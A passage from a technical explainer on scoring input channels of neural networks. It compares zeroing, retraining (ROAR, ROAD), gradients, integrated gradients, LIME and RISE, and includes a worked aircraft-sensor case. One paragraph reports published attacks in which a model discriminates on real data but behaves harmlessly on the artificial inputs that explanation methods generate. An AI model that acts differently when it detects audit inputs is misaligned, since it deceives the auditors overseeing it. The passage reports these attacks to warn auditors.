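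The two designs that received all four bands combined them at different points. In early fusion, the bands enter one network together. In late fusion, RGB and near-infrared pass through separate networks, and a final classifier receives 512 features from each. Godfrey and colleagues shuffled one set of bands among the test images and measured the relative fall in accuracy. The early-fusion networks relied more on RGB, and the late-fusion networks relied more on near-infrared.

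Godfrey and colleagues suggest this is because RGB makes up three quarters of the input in early fusion but only half of the features that reach the final classifier in late fusion. The explanation didn't hold for a second task, in which networks labelled each pixel of a satellite image as ground, building, water and so on. Both designs relied more on RGB, and late fusion relied on near-infrared even less than early fusion did. But Godfrey and colleagues trained only one network per design for this task, compared with five for the aircraft task, so the reversal could be due to a single training run.

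They also added noise, blur and simulated weather to one set of bands at a time. Damage to RGB affected the early-fusion aircraft classifier slightly more than damage to the other bands, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Damage to either set affected the late-fusion classifier about equally. These results agree only roughly with the shuffling scores, perhaps because shuffling supplies the bands of a different aircraft, while a blurred band still shows the right one.

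Someone buying a satellite camera can conclude from the four accuracies that near-infrared adds almost nothing for this task. But the accuracies can't be used to predict which aircraft classifier would fail if the near-infrared sensor failed, because that depends on the network's design.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers also use retraining to test attribution methods. The best-known procedure is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018).

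1. Train a network and use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

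The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. Two controls don't use the network to choose which pixels to remove. One removes random pixels, and the other removes pixels along edges in the picture.

Hooker and colleagues found that three common methods did no better than random removal: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method). Two methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random. When 90% of pixels were chosen at random and replaced, a network trained on intact photographs got 0.5% right, but a network retrained on the altered photographs got 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact ones. Most of the loss in the first case therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs and not from missing information.

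Hooker and colleagues also compared testing with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features. Four features contained a weak signal about the class, and all 16 contained a much stronger shared noise. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, but a retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly favors a ranking that puts uninformative features first.

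Another interpretation is that the 12 features are suppressors, which the original model uses to cancel noise in the four informative features. A retrained model can cancel that noise by comparing the four with one another. The original model's loss of accuracy would then reflect its reliance on the 12 features, while the retrained model's accuracy would show how much information the other four hold.

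### Why ROAR scores can mislead

The shape of a removed region can reveal the class. If an attribution method finds a bird perfectly, ROAR replaces the bird with a bird-shaped patch of grey, and the new network can learn to recognise the outline. Accuracy then stays high, so a good method gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant called ROAD (remove and debias) to reduce it. The leak arises because the removed pixels differ from image to image. An ordinary retraining ablation doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the same channel from every item.

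Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe a separate weakness. They blurred the maps of pixel scores before removing any pixels. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it can't add information about what the network relies on. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

This seems to happen because blurred maps mark compact patches for removal. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. A retrained network got 71% right with the scattered pixels removed, but only 28% with the rectangle removed. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but not a large hole. ROAR therefore gives better scores to methods that produce smooth maps, whether or not those maps describe the network.

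The poor results for integrated gradients conflict with the method's theory, which guarantees several desirable properties. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) offers an explanation. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score downwards, so pixels with negative scores remain. These pixels count against the predicted class in the original network, but they often lie on the object and contain plenty of information about it. The new network learns to use them, so its accuracy stays high.

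Part of an object can get a negative score even if it raises the logit of the correct class, because it may raise the logit of a competing class more. If a patch of a kite adds 0.5 to the "kite" logit and 1.0 to the logit of the main competing class, "parachute", an attribution method that explains the probability of "kite" will correctly give the patch a negative score.

Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and retrained on those, so a good method should preserve accuracy in this test. Integrated gradients came first on all three of their small image collections, whereas under ROAR it had ranked best on one and worst on another. They treat this result as support for the new test, but the reasoning is partly circular because they had picked integrated gradients in advance as the method that ought to win. On a large transformer, integrated gradients was hardly better than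 random even under their own tests, which they attribute to weaknesses of the method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and found that it barely distinguished between the methods.

More fundamentally, Cai and colleagues point out that a trained network may not use all the useful information in its data, and this applies to channels too. A retrained network may find information that the original ignored, in which case we can't use its high accuracy to judge whether the attributions described the original correctly.

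### A different network or an unfamiliar input

Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain. They reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well. For a single channel, the inequality supports this. If even the best new network loses ten points of accuracy without the channel, the original must lose at least ten when an analyst zeroes it. But if the retrained network loses no accuracy, as with the thermometer, the original may still depend on the channel completely.

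The reason to retrain is that unfamiliar inputs can lower a network's accuracy, and the fall to 0.5% shows how severe this effect can be. But that experiment replaced 90% of every image. Zeroing one electrode out of 128 changes the input far less, while masking three satellite bands out of 13 may be closer to that experiment. An auditor who switches to a retrained network to avoid this problem is measuring the wrong network. Trying several replacement values on the original network is better.

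As a compromise, Cai and colleagues freeze the original network's hidden layers and retrain only the final classifier on altered inputs. They use a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual passes through it, which makes the procedure about 100 times faster than full retraining. They tested it on pixels, but an analyst could do the same with a zeroed channel. If most of the lost accuracy returns, the hidden layers still carried the necessary information and the old classifier wasn't using it correctly. If it doesn't return, the hidden layers depended on the channel.

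Zeroing channels first can also save someone choosing sensors many training runs. A channel with a small accuracy drop, such as B9 or B10, can be removed without retraining, so only the channels with large drops require training a new network. Two channels that can substitute for each other would each show a small drop when zeroed alone, so the analyst should zero all the candidates for removal together before discarding them.

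## How zeroing compares with gradients and other ways of scoring inputs

Zeroing and retraining both measure accuracy on many items. Most other attribution methods explain a network's score for one class on a single item, so they often rank inputs differently from zeroing. Some of these methods use the gradient, which requires no change to the input, while others hide random parts of the input and compare the results.

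### Three scores from the gradient

The gradient of a logit $z_k$ with respect to an input value $x_i$, written $\partial z_k/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ rises slightly from its current value and all other inputs stay the same. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradients for every input value.

A steep slope matters little if the input is close to zero anyway. Gradient times input takes this into account by multiplying the two:

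$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrated gradients averages the slope over a whole range of inputs instead of measuring it at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $b$ and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, changing all the values together:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

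Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at evenly spaced points, usually 20 to 300 of them, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The resulting scores add up to $z_k(x) - z_k(b)$, the difference between the logits for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A channel's score is the sum of the scores of its samples or pixels.

Gradients take much less computation than zeroing for scoring individual pixels, but this advantage shrinks or disappears for whole channels. With 15 sensors, zeroing takes 16 forward passes per item, whereas integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 51 forward and 51 backward passes.

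### Why the scores agree on a linear model

For a linear model and a baseline of zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients both equal the change in the logit from zeroing. Let the logit be

$$z_k(x) = a + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input is $w_i x_i$. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the change in input, which also gives $(x_i - 0)\,w_i = w_i x_i$. Zeroing $x_i$ removes only the term $w_i x_i$ from the sum, so the logit falls by that amount. For a channel with many samples, all three methods give the sum of $w_i x_i$ over those samples.

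Even here, the gradient alone can rank the inputs differently. In the earlier investment example, the gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would earn more in the second investment, although the first accounts for most of the investor's final capital. Ancona and colleagues point out that the gradient is useful for deciding which input to change, while the other scores describe what each input contributed.

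They also prove a kind of converse. If, for every set of inputs, the individual scores add up to the loss from removing the whole set, the model must be linear or at least behave linearly on the task, so one score per input is not enough to describe interactions.

### Where the scores differ

Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the tiny network

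$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

at $x = 2$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is therefore 0, and so is the gradient. Multiplying by the input doesn't help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because $2 \times 0$ is still 0. Zeroing $x$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, a score of 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

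This problem, called saturation, also affects smooth functions. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where zeroing the input lowers the output by 0.993 but the gradient is only 0.034. Probabilities saturate whenever a network is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Gradients of the probability may therefore be tiny for every channel on the items the network is most certain about. Taking gradients of the logit instead avoids this particular cause of saturation.

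With two inputs, integrated gradients and zeroing can also disagree. The table gives the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in three functions, with a baseline of zero.

| Function | Input | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

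Ancona and colleagues show that zeroing, too, multiplies an input by an average slope:

$$z_k(x) - z_k(x^{(-i)}) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\big(x_1, \ldots, \alpha x_i, \ldots, x_n\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This formula changes only $x_i$, while integrated gradients changes all the inputs together. In $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, if $x_2$ stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1, so the slope for $x_1$ is 0 along the whole path. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the sum stays below 1 for the first half of the path, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

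For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input at every point on the path. But zeroing $x_2$ would also reduce the output to 0, so an engineer who removed the $x_2$ sensor because of its zero score would break the system. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Shapley values give each input 0.5, and they regard the choice between the two methods as somewhat subjective.

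Ancona and colleagues tested how often such differences matter in trained networks. For images and film reviews, they removed random sets of up to about 80% of the inputs and compared the change in the output with the sum of those inputs' scores. Zeroing scores correlated perfectly with the change for single inputs, as they must, but the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients correlated better on large sets. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same results because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

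Integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. The method can also evaluate the network on unfamiliar inputs. With EEG and a baseline of zero, the point halfway between the baseline and the input is a recording with half the usual amplitude in every channel, and the training data may not include any recordings like it.

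### Explaining one output or measuring performance

Measuring an accuracy drop requires labels. The gradient of a logit can be computed without them, and it shows which inputs affect the network's score for a class, whether or not that class is correct.

Zeroing a channel can change every prediction without lowering accuracy, if it corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong. An attribution for the predicted class could still give that channel a high score on every item.

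The gradient of accuracy isn't a useful score, because it is zero nearly everywhere. A very small change in the input almost never changes which class has the largest logit. The analyst can instead use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, which is $-0.5$ when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and $-0.01$ when it gives 0.99. Gradients of the loss therefore come mainly from items that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence. A channel that the network uses to classify other items correctly with high confidence may get a low score, even though zeroing it could turn many of those items into errors.

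### Averaging gradients to rank channels

Gradients vary from item to item, and averaging them can hide a channel's effect. In the earlier example with two random signs, the network computes the product $x_1 x_2$, and zeroing either channel lowers accuracy by 50 points. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $+1$ on half the items and $-1$ on the other half, so its average is zero.

Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem in general. In a linear model with standardised inputs, the average of $w_i x_i$ over the dataset is zero for every input, however large its weight, because the average of $x_i$ is zero. Integrated gradients and the local score from zeroing average to zero for the same reason, as long as the analyst explains the same class's logit on every item.

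Absolute values prevent this cancellation. In the example with random signs, the average absolute gradient is 1 for both channels. But absolute values remove the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, and they can inflate a channel's score if the analyst applies them before adding up the samples within a recording.

Suppose two channels have 2,500 samples each, all equal to 1. A linear model gives channel A alternating weights of $+1$ and $-1$, and channel B a weight of 0.1 on every sample. The absolute gradients add up to 2,500 for A and 250 for B. However, zeroing A leaves the logit unchanged because A's contributions cancel, while zeroing B lowers it by 250. Adding up the signed products $w_i x_i$ within each recording before taking the absolute value gives 0 for A and 250 for B, which matches the effect of zeroing.

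*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gradient map for photographs, which takes the largest absolute gradient among red, green and blue at each pixel. This leaves one value per pixel, so the map can't be used to rank the colours. An analyst who wants a ranking has to keep the three gradients separate.

The gradient also depends on the units of measurement. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts makes the input values a thousand times larger and, if the network's weights shrink to match, the gradients a thousand times smaller. The scores from zeroing and from gradient times input stay the same. Comparing the gradients for a thermometer and a voltmeter makes sense only after putting both inputs on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the ranking.

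### LIME and RISE

LIME and RISE need no gradients. Both hide many random subsets of the input and run the network on each altered copy. They usually hide patches of an image, but the same procedure works for channels.

Let a mask $m$ be a list with one entry per channel, 1 if the channel is intact and 0 if it is hidden, and let $f(x_m)$ be the network's output for the masked item. LIME looks for a simple weighted sum that imitates this output. Sarpong and Commey give the fitting problem, which for a linear imitation is to minimise

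$$\sum_m \pi(m)\Big[f(x_m) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{C}\phi_j m_j\Big]^2 + \Omega(\phi).$$

The weight $\pi(m)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ favours explanations with few nonzero terms. The coefficient $\phi_j$ is the score for channel $j$.

RISE skips the fitting. It adds up the outputs of all the copies in which the channel is visible:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{Mp}\sum_{n=1}^{M} f\big(x_{m^{(n)}}\big)\,m_j^{(n)},$$

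where $M$ is the number of random masks and $p$ is the probability that a channel stays visible. For many masks, this is the average output when channel $j$ is visible.

LIME gives the same local scores as zeroing if an analyst gives it only the intact item and the $C$ copies with one channel zeroed, and leaves out the penalty. The weighted sum then has $C + 1$ numbers to fit to $C + 1$ outputs, so it matches every output exactly. Each $\phi_j$ therefore equals the output for the intact item minus the output with channel $j$ zeroed.

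Masking random subsets of channels also tests what happens when several are missing. For $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the four possible masks give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME gives each channel 0.5, while zeroing one channel at a time gives each 0. RISE with $p = 0.5$ gives each channel 1. But if the input also had a third channel that the function ignored, RISE would give that channel 0.75, the average output over all masks. A positive RISE score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the channel, and the score is only meaningful relative to those of other channels.

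Missingness bias may affect both methods more than it affects zeroing, because many of their masked copies lack at least half the input. The masks are also random, so the analyst should repeat the procedure to see how much the scores vary.

A dishonest developer could exploit the difference between real inputs and the altered copies used for scoring. Sarpong and Commey describe published attacks on LIME and on SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. The attackers trained a model to discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that these methods create. A model could detect a zeroed channel just as easily, so an auditor who suspects deception shouldn't rely on zeroing alone.

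### Four methods on aircraft engines

*LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied zeroing and three gradient-based methods to the same network, which diagnoses faults in Cessna 172 light aircraft from flight records with 2,048 time steps. The network chooses correctly among 19 fault classes 77.0% of the time.

The aircraft have 23 sensors, and the network uses 15 of them. Wei and colleagues chose these by the average absolute gradient of the loss, mutual information with the fault class, weights learned by a network, and engineering judgement. The two fuel gauges ranked high on mutual information, probably because some faults were more common on longer flights, but they ranked low on the gradient because the network's loss barely responded to them. The accuracy of a network with a related design rose from 69.7% to 77.6% after it was retrained without these gauges and six other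 sensors.

For each fault class, they took 30 correctly classified flights and scored the 15 sensors in four ways:

- Input gradient: the absolute gradient, added up over time.
- Occlusion sensitivity: the fall in the probability of the fault class when the whole sensor is set to zero.
- Integrated gradients: 50 steps from a baseline of zero.
- Grad-CAM: a method that weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients.

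The formula they give for Grad-CAM produces a value for each time step but not for each sensor, and they don't explain how they ranked sensors with it. They then compared each method's top five sensors. The table shows the ones that appeared in all four lists.

| Sensor | What it records | Fault classes with full agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| amp1 | Main battery current | 9 | Cylinder cracks, propeller overspeed |
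| CHT2 | Temperature of the second cylinder head | 9 | Rough running, compression problems |
| volt1 | First voltage | 4 | Rocker cover damage, cracked baffles |
| volt2 | Second voltage | 4 | Loose baffle rivets, idling problems |
| CHT3 | Temperature of the third cylinder head | 3 | Oil cooler faults, cracked baffles |

Four lists of five sensors, each drawn at random from the 15, would share an average of $15 \times (1/3)^4$, or about 0.19, sensors. These lists share an average of 1.5 per fault class, so they agree well above chance. But for two classes (damaged or loose intake parts, and leaking intake gaskets), the four lists share no sensor.

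Wei and colleagues' comparison does not clearly support their conclusion that the four methods consistently identify battery current (amp1) as the most universal indicator of faults. The methods agree on amp1 in fewer than half of the classes, and they agree on CHT2 just as often. Integrated gradients ranks amp1 among the top three sensors in only seven of the 12 classes for which they publish its scores.

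Zeroing favoured the current and voltage sensors, while integrated gradients favoured exhaust temperatures. Integrated gradients ranks an exhaust temperature first in six of those 12 classes, yet no exhaust sensor appears in any of the agreed lists. Redundancy could explain this, because the engine has four exhaust temperature sensors. If the network can substitute one for another, zeroing a single sensor will have little effect. Integrated gradients would still divide the credit among them, as it does for $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$.

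The scaling of the data may also explain some of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues used min-max scaling, so zero stands for each sensor's lowest reading. If a voltage is usually close to its maximum in flight, zeroing it moves it across almost its whole range, and the network receives readings that describe a dead electrical system alongside a running engine. A sensor with a few extreme peaks would have ordinary values near 0, so zeroing it would change little. Integrated gradients starts from the same zeros but moves all the sensors together, so it doesn't produce this mismatch, and the input gradient uses no baseline. Repeating the comparison with each sensor's average as the baseline would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scaling.

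The study's zeroing scores measure probabilities rather than drops in accuracy, and only on flights that the network had already classified correctly. This sample has no wrong answers for zeroing to correct, so the scores can't reveal a sensor that often causes the network to misclassify flights.

To validate the methods, Wei and colleagues added noise to single flight records. In their main example, the probability of the correct fault fell from 0.854 to 0.339, and the attributions spread out over the whole flight. They take this as evidence that the attributions reflect the features the network relies on. However, the example is a leaking intake gasket, one of the two faults for which the four methods have no top-five sensor in common. All four sets of attributions became more diffuse, so the test can't show which ranking was right.

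Methods for scoring inputs often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline and a definition of a missing input. Otherwise it may reflect only the difference between the methods.

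### Deletion tests and their circularity

Researchers often compare attribution methods with a deletion test. They remove inputs in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and record the output after each removal. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the deletion score for an image with $N$ pixels as

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_t\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

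where $p_t$ is the probability of the explained class and $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring pixels. A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell quickly. The insertion test, which the work on rerouted predictions used, adds the pixels in the same order instead, and a high score is good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

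Judging zeroing by a deletion test is partly circular. If the test removes whole channels by setting them to zero, its first step repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. On the same items and with the same measure of performance, no other method can do better at that step, even if zeros are a terrible replacement and the fall in performance comes entirely from missingness bias.

Its advantage may not last beyond the first step. Take the function

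$$f(x) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

with all three inputs equal to 1, so that the output is 1.2. Zeroing gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, and integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Ranking method | Order of removal | Output after one, two and three removals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.47 |

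Zeroing does better after one removal, but integrated gradients does better overall because it removes both backups early. Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing pixels in the order given by zeroing changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objects to deletion tests for a related reason. When two inputs are redundant, the first one removed looks useless, even if the attribution method correctly credited both.

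Another method is to optimise the score directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings with good deletion and insertion scores, which they take as their definition of a good attribution. They have to guard against shortcuts that exploit individual pixels. A network trained this way should do well on the test, so a good score is weak evidence that it has found what the original network uses on intact images.

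Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that any such experiment could establish whether an attribution method is good. When performance falls after a removal, the cause may be the unnatural input, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method, and they found no test that could separate the three. They therefore set out properties that every method should have, such as completeness, and looked for a method that had them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only suitable method, and they prove uniqueness from four revised sets of assumptions. Even if the proofs are correct, the assumptions may not suit every purpose. Zeroing violates completeness, for example, but someone who wants to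 know what happens when one sensor fails doesn't need scores that add up.

### Tests with a known answer

Zhou and colleagues avoid the circularity by building data where they know what the network must use. They collected photographs of similar bird species and gave each picture one of two labels at random, so the birds were useless for predicting the label. They then altered every picture that had the first label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that predicts the labels accurately on new pictures must be using the alteration.

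They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. An ideal method would place almost all its attribution inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested, which included plain gradients and LIME, did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture.

The same design would work for input channels. An analyst could assign random labels to recordings, encode each label as a signal added to the same channel, and train a network on them. Zeroing that channel should reduce accuracy to chance, and zeroing any other channel should make no difference. If zeroing another channel clearly lowered accuracy, that would suggest that the zeros themselves disturb the network. The test uses a newly trained network, so it checks the method on that kind of data but can't confirm the scores of an existing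 network.

The next table compares the main methods for an input with $C$ channels. "Outputs" means the analyst only has to run the network, and "gradients" means the analyst also needs access to its internal computations.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop from zeroing | How much accuracy does this network lose when the channel is zero? | Outputs, labels | $C + 1$ forward passes over the test set | Zero isn't neutral; misses channels that back each other up |
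| Gradient | How does a class score respond to a tiny change? | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per item | Close to zero under saturation; depends on units |
| Gradient times input | What would removal do if the slope stayed constant? | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per item | Close to zero under saturation |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the inputs? | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes per item | Depends on the baseline; can give no credit to an essential input |
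| LIME | Which weighted sum of channels best imitates the output on masked copies? | Outputs | One forward pass per mask and item | Unfamiliar inputs; varies with the random masks |
| RISE | How high is the class score, on average, when the channel is visible? | Outputs | One forward pass per mask and item | Gives positive scores to channels the network ignores |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the network lose when the channel comes from another item? | Outputs, labels | $CK + 1$ forward passes over the test set for $K$ shuffles | False evidence can inflate the score |
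| Shapley values for accuracy | How much accuracy does the channel add, averaged over all orders? | Outputs, labels | Up to $2^C$ forward passes over the test set | Hides whether channels back each other up or work only together |
| Retraining ablation | How much accuracy does a new network lose without the channel? | Training data and procedure | At least one training run per channel | Can miss complete reliance in the existing network |
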